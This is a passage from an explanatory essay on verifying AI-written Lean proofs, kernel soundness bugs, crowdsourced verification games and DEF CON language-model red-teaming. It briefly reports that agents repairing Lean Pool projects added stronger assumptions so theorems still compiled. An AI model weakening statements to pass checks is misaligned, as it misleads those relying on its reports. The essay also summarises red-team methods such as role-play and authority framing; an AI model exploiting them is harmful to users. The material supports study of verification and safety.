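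Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that is harder to spot. It states Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so anyone who tried would soon discover the mistake. For one much longer formal statement, Xena considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that it is right.

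This kind of test works well when a mistake in a definition makes an expected theorem false, but badly when the theorem stays true. If a library mistakenly defined "odd" to mean even, it could still prove that the product of two "odd" numbers is "odd", because the product of two even numbers is even. A successful proof is no reassurance if the mistake makes the theorem too easy to prove, as in the shop example. The best tests are therefore theorems that mathematicians already know to be true and that depend on the details of the definition.

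Nobody seems to have counted how many wrong definitions mathlib's users have found in this way. Van Doorn and colleagues document a related fault that never caused a proof to fail. Someone had written a theorem about ring homomorphisms, which are maps that respect addition and multiplication, as a rule for Lean to apply automatically. The rule had a kind of condition that Lean's automatic search could not supply, so Lean could never apply it. A user could still have cited the theorem by hand without noticing the fault. Van Doorn and colleagues wrote a linter that finds such rules by their form, whether or not anyone has tried to use them.

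## Proof libraries written by AI and the problem of the wrong statement

mathlib's reviewers were already short of time when people wrote most of the proofs. In 2026 AI systems became the main authors of new formal proofs. An archive called Lean Pool held 211 finished Lean projects that September. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, reports that AI wrote the proofs in 102 of them, people in 70, and the two together in 39. One archive isn't a census, but the biggest new proofs of the year also came from AI.

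According to the Lean FRO's history of Lean, OpenAI announced progress on ten research-level problems in August and supplied Lean proofs. In September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard had launched a community project to formalize that theorem in 2024, and people expected it to take years.

According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents worked at once, and their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent can pick an unproved statement from the graph and work on it alone. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab that helped build the platform, describes its projects as "missions" that people and AI agents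 can tackle in parallel. So the agents, much like the volunteers in the Equational Theories Project, needed a shared list of precise tasks that didn't depend on anyone's memory.

The finished proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a run of comparator confirmed that its final statement matches the one already in mathlib. Anthropic has published the files, so outsiders can repeat these checks.

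### Three new collections

mathlib can't absorb proofs at this rate, because people review every change and contributors must be able to explain any code that AI wrote for them. The separate library for AI-written proofs that thequantummilkman discusses was an idea of Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, called "merely-true". It would have accepted anything with a valid proof and ignored duplication, generality and documentation.

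Tau Ceti, Lean Pool's *lean-pool* and Palomar, three collections that opened in 2026, require more than that. The comparison below is based on their published rules and Ilin's account of all three.

| | Tau Ceti | Lean Pool | Palomar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | One connected library built on mathlib | An archive of mostly separate projects | A registry of fixed versions of projects stored elsewhere |
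| Who may contribute | AI systems, which people set to work | People, AI systems or both, with finished projects only | Authors or maintainers of a formalization, whoever or whatever wrote the proof |
| Automatic checks | Compilation, axioms, linters, size limits, AI review | Compilation, axioms, linters, licence, AI review | Match between statement and proof, several kernels, axioms, AI review |
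| What people decide | What to formalize, what reviewers look for, changes to the checking scripts | Whether to merge a project | What the statement says and whether to vouch for it |
| Maintenance | AI workers adapt the library to new versions of mathlib | AI agents repair projects when Lean or mathlib changes | None; authors submit a new version |

Tau Ceti has the strictest division of labour. People write "roadmaps", which set out the mathematics they want in a field, and AI systems write all the Lean code. People also write the rubrics, the public criteria that AI reviewers apply. These include checks for misstated theorems and for "vacuous" ones, which are true only because they claim nothing. A person who finds a fault can report it but leaves the repair to an AI system. The maintainers have built software to start a review whenever someone proposes a change, but it is currently switched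 off, so people start each review by hand.

Tau Ceti's organisers call definitions written by AI "a priori, untrustworthy". They expect trust in each definition to grow as more theorems are built on it, and mathlib's users sometimes discover mistakes by building on definitions in this way. This may work less well when AI systems write the proofs. A person who can't prove an expected theorem may go back and question the definition, but an AI agent told to get a proof accepted could add an assumption and carry on.

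Something a little like this happened during maintenance at Lean Pool. When the archive moved to a new version of Lean in September, 97 of its 191 projects stopped compiling. Agents completed 95 of the 97 repair jobs, and further work got the whole archive to compile again. During the repairs, some supporting theorems acquired stronger assumptions. The kernel accepted these changes, although they made the theorems weaker. Ilin acknowledges that a successful build doesn't show that every statement still means what it did before the upgrade. The paper's figures call for some caution because Ilin created the archive with a colleague and states that AI wrote nearly all of the paper. Lean Pool has since grown to 406 projects and 14.9 million lines.

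Palomar leaves maintenance to the authors and focuses on making claims easy to inspect. A submission contains a statement file of at most 1,000 lines, a proof of any length, and a description in ordinary language. Comparator checks the proof against the statement file, and a language model checks whether the file appears to match the description. Tao (2026) announced the registry in August in *Palomar* and stressed that these checks fall well short of peer review. The language model's check isn't deterministic, so a submission that fails it once might pass on another run. GasStationManager (2026) had proposed a similar registry in February in *VibeRegistry / slopnet*, with human experts approving the statements. Experts are probably better judges, but there are few of them, and new proofs are arriving quickly.

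### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

In 1948 Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n can be written as 1/x + 1/y + 1/z, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10. The conjecture went unproved for decades.

Suppose someone formalizes it but forgets the word "positive", so that x, y and z can be any integers except 0. For odd n, there is now a formula:

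4/n = 2/(n − 1) + 2/(n + 1) − 4/(n(n² − 1))

Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are even and n² − 1 is a multiple of 8, so each term simplifies to 1 divided by an integer, which is negative in the last term. For n = 5, the formula gives 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/30, which is 4/5. Even numbers are easy under either version, because if n = 2m, then 4/n = 1/m + 1/(m + 1) + 1/(m(m + 1)).

A few lines of algebra now prove the formal statement, but they don't solve the famous problem. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, as does an independent checker, and the list of axioms looks normal. Comparator doesn't help if the trusted statement is the one with the missing word. The only way to find the mistake is to compare the formal statement with what Erdős and Straus meant.

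*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, started by Google DeepMind, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Contributors have corrected 291 misstatements so far. More than four in five were translation errors, in which the original text was clear and accurate but the Lean version didn't match it. In other cases the original text relied on an unwritten convention, such as ignoring trivial cases, or was itself wrong. Erdős Problem 978, for instance, concerns whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that aren't divisible by certain powers. After several attempts to formalize it, mathematicians found that the published question needed extra conditions and rewrote it.

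If each of the 291 corrections concerned a different statement, they would cover about 4% of the collection. This figure leaves out mistakes nobody has noticed, so it isn't an error rate. Statements of open problems are also probably wrong more often than average, because there is no proof yet to test them.

Many apparent AI solutions to problems in the collection have turned out to solve misstated versions of them. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing Lean proofs, regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements. People who inspect its results mostly find that the problem was stated wrongly, and they correct the statement. But a related system, AlphaProof Nexus, resolved several open problems, including nine posed by Erdős.

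A misstatement doesn't always ruin the result. Boris Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle to prove the collection's version of Erdős Problem 124, which at first included an unintended extra assumption. A proof that relied on this assumption would have established less than the problem requires, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the result still held.

### What catches a wrong statement

The best protection is probably to have someone else write the statement before the proof exists. Comparing Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with mathlib's statement was convincing because the people who wrote that statement had nothing to gain from making it easier. *Formal Conjectures* has supplied such statements for new results. Its statements on the Jacobian conjecture (a question about when polynomial maps can be undone) and the six-dimensional sphere were public before AI-era claims were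 made about either problem, and formal proofs of those exact statements confirmed both claims. OpenAI also used a *Formal Conjectures* statement for a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and changed only technical details such as notation.

This works only when somebody has written down the right theorem in advance. A researcher with an unexpected result has to supply a new statement. Palomar puts the statement and proof in separate files, which makes the statement easier to read, but the same person can write both. An AI company is in a similar position when it words its own safety claim and supplies the evidence. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization separates the two jobs by requiring new problems to be reviewed before anyone can submit solutions.

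An independent author can still make mistakes, so contributors to the Google DeepMind collection also test their definitions. More than a third of its statements are tests or basic facts that should hold if the definitions are right. Such tests are good at exposing a definition that excludes something it should include, but less good at exposing a missing condition. Every correct example of the Erdős–Straus conjecture, such as 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10, satisfies both the correct and the faulty version. To find the fault, the author would need an example that the statement should exclude, such as 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/30. An author who forgot to require positive numbers probably won't think to test a negative one.

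Automated attempts to prove and disprove a statement can catch errors that its author didn't foresee. A quick disproof suggests that the statement is accidentally false, and a very short proof suggests that it is accidentally trivial. Short proofs are weaker evidence of a mistake now that AI systems solve famous problems, since a surprising proof may be correct and important. Neither signal helps when a statement is wrong but hard, because the AI system may fail both to prove it and to disprove it.

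Finding mistakes is easier if a machine can test what the author meant. The investment firm Paradigm has written a Lean model of Solidity, a programming language for blockchain contracts, and runs a public contest to find programs that behave differently in the model than when compiled and run normally. Each new discrepancy earns one point and no money, according to Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge*. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* explains that software tests each report by running the program both ways, then an AI agent corrects the model or passes the case to a person. Strangers can take part without being trusted, much as they can in a proof project. But the contest depends on Solidity having a working compiler that defines the right answer, and no such program exists for checking whether a formal statement of the Erdős–Straus conjecture matches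 what Erdős and Straus meant.

### How good the AI reviewers are

The new collections rely on AI to do much of the reading that people do for mathlib. Caldwell (2026), in *ProofJudge*, tested whether AI judges prefer the same proofs as mathlib's reviewers. The test used 218 pairs from mathlib's history, each made up of an early version of a proof that reviewers had sent back and the version they eventually accepted. The judge scored the two versions separately, with no indication that they formed a pair, on qualities such as structure, use of existing theorems and how well the theorem was stated. It could search mathlib as it scored. Caldwell counted the judge as right if it gave the accepted version the higher score.

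Six models judging pairs of proofs were right between 63.5% and 80.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one pair, the early version rebuilt a result that mathlib already had. Every judge marked it down in every run, and an ordinary linter couldn't have found the problem. But rerunning the same judge on the same proofs changed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts.

The best score may also be slightly inflated, because it belongs to Claude Sonnet 5, which Caldwell had also used to choose pairs with significant differences between the two versions. Mathlib's reviewers must also judge close cases. On the merge decisions in *MathlibPR*, even AI agents struggled to tell finished changes from ones that merely compiled.

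Lean Pool's records from real use show similar disagreement. When its AI service reviewed the same proposal more than once, the verdicts matched in only 37 of 69 comparisons. Some of the code had changed between reviews, so part of the disagreement may have been justified. Thorough reviews are also expensive. Early reports cost a median of about 20 cents each, but six later reports, which covered large projects in sections, cost a median of $89 at list prices. The maintainers had switched the service off by 21 September.

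Several judges voting may do better than one. *APE-Bench* (2025) used the majority verdict of three AI judges on whether a change to mathlib followed the instructions, and reports 90.6% agreement with human experts. Voting should remove some of the random variation between runs, but it helps less with mistakes that all the judges tend to make. Judges built on the same model as the proof's author may well misread a problem in the same way.

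These studies don't measure how often AI reviewers catch a misstated theorem. Caldwell measured agreement with reviewers about quality, and Ilin had no independent record of which verdicts were correct. Researchers could test this directly by deleting one condition from each of several statements known to be correct and counting how many of the faulty versions the reviewers reject. They would also need to include some unaltered statements, because otherwise a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Tau Ceti's prototype software, in which people and AI systems compare reviews of the same code, could be adapted for this test.

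## When the checker itself was wrong

In July 2026, Lean's kernel wrongly accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. People who look for wrong statements in AI-written proofs usually assume that the kernel checks the proofs correctly. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found a counterexample.

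### Two faults in one proof

Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with help from AI and published it on 25 July. It had no unfinished steps and passed a week-old version of Chris Bailey's nanoda, a Rust program that is the main independent checker for Lean. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold, and reported the fault.

A proof of False is the worst thing a kernel can accept, because every other statement follows from it. For example, if 0 = 1 in ordinary arithmetic, then multiplying both sides by any number x gives 0 = x, so all numbers are equal and every equation between numbers is true. Anyone who can prove False can both prove and disprove the Collatz conjecture without knowing anything about it.

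Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released a patched version the same day. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes their account at length. Surprisingly, Lean and nanoda had unrelated faults. When Lean's kernel processed one complicated kind of data-type definition, it discarded part of the definition without checking it. nanoda did check that part, but the old version left out a different check. Kumar's proof had something in the discarded part that the old nanoda accepted.

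Two clerks might check the same contract, one never looking at page 7 and the other reading every page but never comparing the signatures. A forger would get past both by putting a bad signature on page 7.

Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both faults came to light around the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

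An honest user was very unlikely to encounter the fault in Lean. Ordinary source code goes through other parts of Lean before it reaches the kernel, and these would have caught the bad definition. To bypass them, someone has to write a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean compiles a file, and use it to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

It probably also helped that the false result was sensational. Far fewer people would have tried to find out what was wrong with a false proof of a dull lemma in a large archive.

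### What other searches found

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin, who had started bbchallenge, used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of a contradiction in several proof checkers. The search found seven in Rocq, some in independent checkers, and none in Lean's official kernel. The July fault was probably already in that kernel, since lean4lean had it too, in code ported from the kernel. How convincing it is when a search finds nothing therefore depends on the searcher's record of finding known faults.

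Lean's developers fixed a first fault on 22 July, three days before Kumar published. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways.

The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33, released in August, list twelve changes to the kernel. They describe five as fixing soundness problems, including the two from July, and say a sixth may also fix one. Two of the five fixed problems that could let a false proof past comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

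Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, which the developers closed in September. Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.34 describe them:

- Lean's kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons and reused them in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions.
- A test inside the kernel answered "no" in some cases where it should have rejected the input.
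- A counter in Lean's runtime, the software underneath the kernel that manages memory, could overflow. Turning this into a false proof took a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

The faults affected different checkers:

| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a definition left unchecked (July) | Affected | Not affected, but the older version had another fault | Affected |
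| Reused comparisons (September) | Affected | Rejects both known exploits | Not reported |
| Wrong "no" (September) | Affected | Affected | Believed unaffected |
| Overflowing counter (September) | Affected | Unaffected | Not reported |

A false proof can also exploit faults outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a fault, which the security firm found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It was in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When asked for a part at an extremely distant position, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version gave the whole text. A proof that used both versions could therefore show that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction in a few lines, and Lean displayed its usual blue ticks.

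This error was easy to expose. The compiled version can enter a proof only through native_decide, which the Equational Theories Project banned, and Lean records each use of it as an extra axiom. Anyone who listed the theorem's axioms in Lean would have seen a fourth beside the standard three. The Collatz disproof needed no extra axiom, so checking the axioms would not have exposed it.

### How comparator works

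In May 2025 Jason Rute argued in the Zulip Chat Archive that Lean needed a checker that people could feel reasonably safe using on AI-generated proofs and proof bounties. The Lean FRO later built comparator to judge AI systems in a series of mathematics competitions. The trusted statement goes into a challenge file, and the other party's version, with its proof, goes into a solution file. Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

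1. Comparator compiles the challenge file in a sandbox, which limits what running code can change on the computer.
2. It exports the compiled result to a plain format, also in a sandbox.
3. It compiles and exports the solution file in the same way.
4. It compares the statements in the two exports, along with every definition they depend on. If the solution redefines "odd" to make a theorem about odd numbers easier, it fails here.
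5. It checks that the proof uses only axioms the user has approved.
6. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda as well if the user has switched that on.

Exporting matters because compiling a Lean file can run any code its author put in it. That code might tamper with Lean's memory and make an unchecked theorem look checked. From step 4 on, comparator works with data instead of a running program, so Hulin's fault, which needed a hostile program running next to the kernel, did not affect it. The fault behind the Collatz disproof did affect it, because the bad definition survived the export and the kernel mishandled it again in step 6.

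The documentation promises a correct result only under six assumptions:

- The user controls or trusts everything the challenge file imports, and the project's build settings.
- The user has not already compiled the solution or any other hostile file, which could have altered the challenge.
- The sandbox and export programs are installed where comparator can find them.
- The sandbox works, and the solution doesn't exploit a bug to escape from it.
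- Lean's kernel is correct or, if the user has switched nanoda on, at least one of the two is.
- The user is not running comparator from a privileged account.

On 25 July the fifth assumption was false for anyone whose copy of nanoda was a week old. The fourth is also a concern, because the recommended command for running comparator contains a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox.

Comparator is weaker when the challenge leaves part of the answer open. For example, a challenge might ask whether a conjecture is true by having the solver supply a statement and prove it equivalent to the conjecture. The intended statement is "true" or "false", but a solver could cheat by supplying the conjecture itself and proving, correctly, that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation requires a further check of all such solutions, possibly by a person.

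### Accidental mistakes and deliberate ones

Several independent checkers are very unlikely to all miss the same accidental mistake. If each checker misses one in 1,000 and they fail independently, two checkers will both miss only one in a million. This argument is weaker for false results that aren't accidental.

An attacker can get a false proof past several checkers only if each has at least one fault that the attacker can find and use. The rate at which a checker misses random mistakes hardly matters, because an attacker doesn't submit mistakes at random. If each checker has an even chance of having a usable fault, the chance that they all do is 1 in 4 for two checkers and 1 in 32 for five. Even odds are not especially pessimistic, given that researchers found usable faults in both the official kernel and nanoda within a few months. More checkers still help, but far less than the one-in-a-million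 figure suggests. Because all the checkers are public, an attacker can also test a forged proof against them in private and publish it only when they all accept it.

The attacker has to get a single proof past all the checkers. Having a fault in each isn't always enough, because one checker may reject the trick that works on another. The July fault was unusually convenient because Lean's kernel ignored a whole part of the definition, which the attacker could fill with whatever the other checker mishandled. The Lean Language Reference warns that this fault could be combined with unrelated bugs in external checkers, and advises anyone dealing with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

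Even for accidental mistakes, the argument works only if the checkers are independent, and many aren't. The 36 entries on Lean Kernel Arena include two versions of the official kernel and several pairs that look like variants of one program. The arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental, modified copy of nanoda. The arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* states that lean4lean comes directly from the official kernel, probably shares some of its bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

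Programmers who start from scratch can still make the same mistake. The wrong "no" that Selsam found affected both Lean's official kernel, written in C++, and nanoda, written in Rust. One possible reason is that everyone who writes a checker has to copy the official kernel, and so may copy its errors. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) explained in January that they had little else to rely on as a specification. When nanoda differed from the official kernel on a harmless point, Bailey changed nanoda to match.

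Lean Kernel Arena gives a rough idea of how good the alternatives are. Breitner had five checkers in February, and writing tests for them had already exposed problems in both of the serious outside ones. By late November the Arena had 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97, but nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. Running one of these nine alongside the official kernel is still better than using the official kernel alone, as long as every checker has to agree. But a perfect score shows only that a checker handles the faults people already know about.

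### Many kernels or a smaller one

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, on the July fault: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura added that AIs are very good at exploiting such bugs.

His answer is to have many kernels. Lean's June slides (2026) point out that when two independent kernels disagree about a proof, they reveal a bug that neither would have caught alone. Anyone may write a kernel and submit it to the Arena. After the July fault, the Lean FRO promised to invest in more tests and more independent checkers. The approach has worked on real exploits, as nanoda rejected both exploits built on the reused comparisons, but it can't catch a fault that all the kernels share.

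Mario Carneiro wants to prove a checker correct as well. His paper *Lean4Lean* (2024) argues that ordinary testing is poorly suited to soundness bugs, because they tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. He therefore wrote the lean4lean checker in Lean itself, so that he could reason about it formally. That makes it less independent than a checker written from scratch, but the published version of *Lean4Lean* reports that the verification work has already exposed one soundness bug.

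Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. In July he responded to the false disproof with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He was careful not to gloat, and pointed out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

Paulson prefers a design that Robin Milner invented about fifty years ago for the proof assistant LCF (Paulson, 2026, *Why not just use Lean?*). The programming language treats "theorem" as a protected data type, and the only functions that can create a theorem are the rules of logic. Programs outside the kernel can be arbitrarily complicated, but they can obtain a theorem only by calling those functions. The system checks each step as it happens, so it doesn't need to store the proof.

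HOL Light, which the Flyspeck team used, follows this design. A commenter on Hacker News points out that its kernel has almost no built-in ability to run programs. Users have to construct recursive functions from simpler logic outside the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for recursion and complicated data types. The July fault and another of the five soundness problems on the August list were in those rules. A mistake in the corresponding part of HOL Light would normally have made a proof fail instead of producing a false theorem. That is good evidence for Paulson's view, though a smaller kernel would not have prevented the counter overflow in the software underneath it.

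Critics of the small-kernel design argue that a kernel that can run programs is useful because proofs can then contain working algorithms. Such a kernel also saves time. Coq could run the Busy Beaver deciders directly, whereas Flyspeck's inequalities took HOL Light thousands of processor-hours.

Another commenter, in a separate Hacker News discussion, is sceptical about comparing proof assistants by their number of reported soundness bugs, because the count depends on how hard people look. Lean attracted unusual attention in 2026, much of it from AI models, so a longer list of known bugs doesn't prove that Lean has more bugs than other proof assistants.

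For anyone dealing with untrusted proofs, the most serious objection to the LCF design is that it depends on the programming language to protect the theorem type. HOL Light runs in OCaml, and people know ways to get around OCaml's protection. Carneiro (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, wrote that the popular attitude is that users should take care not to exploit these tricks. This is sensible among colleagues but useless against an author who is trying to cheat. A system that doesn't store proofs also leaves nothing for a second checker to examine, unless someone modifies it to record them, as Mark Adams did for the main part of Flyspeck.

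Paulson's proposal would make faults less likely, and de Moura's would catch more of those that remain. The two are compatible, but Lean's users can already run a second kernel, while a much smaller official kernel would require redesigning how Lean handles data types and recursion.

### Checking old proofs again

A formal proof is a certificate, so people can check it again when a better checker becomes available. Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security work to recheck their existing proofs with the patched kernel. This takes most users little work. The July fixes came as point releases with no other changes, so people on version 4.32 could install them without first adapting their proofs to a new version of Lean.

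Re-checking also limits what an attacker can gain. A forged proof has to pass every checker that exists when it is published, and then every later one that anyone runs on it. Kumar's disproof lasted three days. Forgers might do better to tamper with the copies of a checker that people download. One commenter on Hacker News expects such attempts to become much more common than soundness bugs. Frequent updates, the remedy for an outdated nanoda, would then carry a risk too.

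The faults do not seem to have invalidated any theorem proved in good faith. According to the September release notes, all three of that month's faults needed deliberately constructed input and matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for projects that compile only their own code. Lean Kernel Arena provides stronger evidence because it re-checks all of mathlib. Version 4.35 of the official kernel, released after all these fixes, accepts all of it, as do 24 of the other 35 entries. Most of the rest are unfinished or too slow to check the whole library.

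The stricter kernel can now refuse a valid proof in one unusual case, when checking it involves a whole number larger than 128 MB (over 300 million decimal digits). The developers set this limit to stop a short proof from making the kernel compute a number many gigabytes long. Anyone who needs a larger number can raise the limit.

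## Members of the public as verifiers: DARPA's verification games and the DEF CON AI events

Nearly everyone who contributed to the proof projects could program or knew some mathematics. The bbchallenge volunteers, for instance, wrote their own deciders. From about 2012 to 2015, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to involve people without such skills. It funded teams to turn questions about software safety into free online games. Anyone aged 18 or over could play, according to the programme's web page, *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification*.

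Formally verifying software means proving that a program is free of a certain kind of fault. Trained engineers do this work, and they are too expensive to use on anything but small, critical components. The University of Washington's *Verification Games* (2016) presents one team's results with two games it built, Flow Jam and its successor, Paradox.

### How a security question becomes a puzzle

Suppose a program asks for a file name and puts the answer into a command for the operating system. Someone could type a file name followed by a second command, and the computer would run both. This is called command injection. Programmers prevent this attack by first passing the input through a quoting step, which makes the operating system treat the input as plain text.

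To prove that a program is safe from such attacks, the team's software gives every variable one of two labels, "trusted" or "untrusted", and works out which rules the labels must obey. Here is a very small program:

1. a = whatever the user types
2. b = a
3. run b as a command

Line 1 means that a must be untrusted. Line 2 means that b can be trusted only if a is. Line 3 means that b must be trusted. No choice of labels obeys all three rules, and the program is indeed open to attack. If the programmer changes line 2 to b = quote(a), the rule for that line disappears. Then a can be untrusted and b trusted, which proves that the revised program has no command injection.

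Flow Jam presented such rules as a network of cables. Paradox drew each variable as a dot, coloured light or dark blue to show its label, and connected it to the rules it appeared in. The game marked every broken rule as a conflict, and the player recoloured dots to remove as many conflicts as possible. Players didn't need to know that the picture represented a program.

A large program produces a huge picture, and finding the best colouring for it can take a computer far too long. Paradox therefore gives players "paintbrushes", which let them select a group of dots and have a solver find good colours for that group alone. Players decide which areas to work on and in what order.

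A colouring with no conflicts is a certificate. The team's software writes the labels into the program, and a type-checker tests whether they are consistent with the code. A careless or dishonest player can't get a false proof accepted, because the type-checker would reject the labels. If conflicts remain, an expert looks at the lines of code that cause them, which may contain a real vulnerability.

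An expert also has to mark in advance which library functions need trusted input. If the expert forgets one that runs commands, the puzzle lacks a rule, and the type-checker may approve an unsafe program. A wrong definition in a formal proof creates the same weakness.

### What the players added

Over 7,000 people played Flow Jam or Paradox, for about 7,500 hours in total, and submitted more than 50,000 solutions. During the project, the team proved four results about Hadoop-common, 100,000 lines of Java code in a widely used program:

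- Engineers labelled the code by hand and proved that it has no command injection. They found five bugs on the way.
- They also proved by hand that the code formats text correctly, and found one error.
- Software worked out the labels for a proof that the code follows its documented rules for locking shared data. Nobody played a game for this one.
- Players' solutions provided the labels for a new proof that the code has no command injection.

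The players therefore contributed to one proof, and the engineers had already proved the same thing by hand. This was good evidence that the whole process works, from program to puzzle to checked proof, but weak evidence that it needs players. The team listed comparing players with fully automatic solvers as future work.

The team also tested whether the games save money. Two developers each verified that the same program, about 46,000 lines long, contains no built-in passwords or keys. The one who started from scratch needed 45 minutes, 38 of them manual work. The other started from labels produced by the game and needed four minutes, one of them manual. These times leave out the hours people spent playing and the computing needed to make the levels. The test involved only one program and one developer per method, and the game had supplied only 23 labels. The test suggests that a crowd can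 save an expert's time, but it doesn't show that the whole process is cheaper.

DARPA's *Crowd-sourced Formal Verification Program Generates Thousands of Software Annotations* (2015) reported that the programme's initial phase helped produce hundreds of thousands of annotations. An annotation is only a label like "trusted", so this figure is a better measure of how much people played than of how much software anyone verified.

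### Why people played, and why they stopped

Real programs make dull puzzles. Some levels had enormous sections that didn't affect the solution, and others kept repeating the same structure. In a survey of Flow Jam players, randomly generated levels designed to be complex got an average preference rating of 65%, against 30% for levels made from real code. For Paradox, the designers cut out irrelevant parts and had the computer solve the easy levels.

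Test players also lost interest when they didn't understand what they were doing. The designers at first gave them a brush that solved conflicts automatically. The designers later added tutorial levels in which players had to change variables by hand, and test players then had a better sense of purpose.

Many people left Flow Jam without submitting their work. At one point the team had about 3,300 submissions from some 100,000 levels played. Paradox submits a player's colouring automatically whenever the score improves, and other players can continue from that colouring. The designers could do this because a computer can score an unfinished solution immediately.

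The team also tried paying people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Players got 10 cents per level and up to $1.25 more if they kept improving their score. A level had 10 to 20 solutions within 48 hours, compared with a few weeks on the volunteer site. Paid and unpaid players each earned about half of the high scores, so the team concluded paying was the better option. Twenty solutions would have cost at most $27, not counting Amazon's fees.

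The research institute SRI, which helped create another of the games, Xylem, drew a different lesson. Patrick Lincoln, who directed its computer science laboratory, told Santa Cruz Tech Beat (2015) that the approach needed "a more sophisticated game for a more sophisticated audience". The later proof projects partly support this view, since their volunteers knew what the problem was and wanted to solve it.

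### DEF CON 2023: 21 tasks and eight models

DEF CON is a hacking convention in Las Vegas. In August 2023, the organisations SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence invited everyone there to try to make language models misbehave. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

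Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They could choose from 21 tasks and submit a conversation when they thought they had succeeded. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but these counts give 42.3%. The higher figure would make sense if it excluded about 430 submissions that graders had not yet reached. The slides don't identify the graders.

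A machine could check the results of some tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number. For others, such as getting it to make false claims about economic events, graders could check the output against Wikipedia. But they could not use a reference work to decide whether a model had been "apologetic" about human rights violations.

Participants also spread their effort unevenly. The credit card task attracted 2,350 conversations, about twelve times as many as the least popular task, which was to show that a model treats people inconsistently because it overcorrects for a minority group. A topic might therefore have few accepted submissions only because few people tried it.

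The acceptance rate isn't a failure rate for the models either, because people submitted only conversations they thought had worked. It also can't be used to compare companies. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints part of the organisers' final report, explains that the data carry no vendor labels. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra safeguards.

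The event was more useful for learning how models fail. Models often gave false or biased answers when participants asked them to play a role or write a story, or when participants sounded like authorities on the subject. Ordinary users do these things too, so they may get such answers without trying to.

### DEF CON 2024: a flaw has to contradict the documentation

The next year's event covered a single system, which combined OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with WildGuard, a model that filters harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants wrote 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available in bounties.

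A "flaw" here meant behaviour outside the intent and scope set out in the model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. The judges asked whether a problem mattered, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card. One bad answer was rarely enough to show a flaw, because the card's claims were statistical, such as the claim that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

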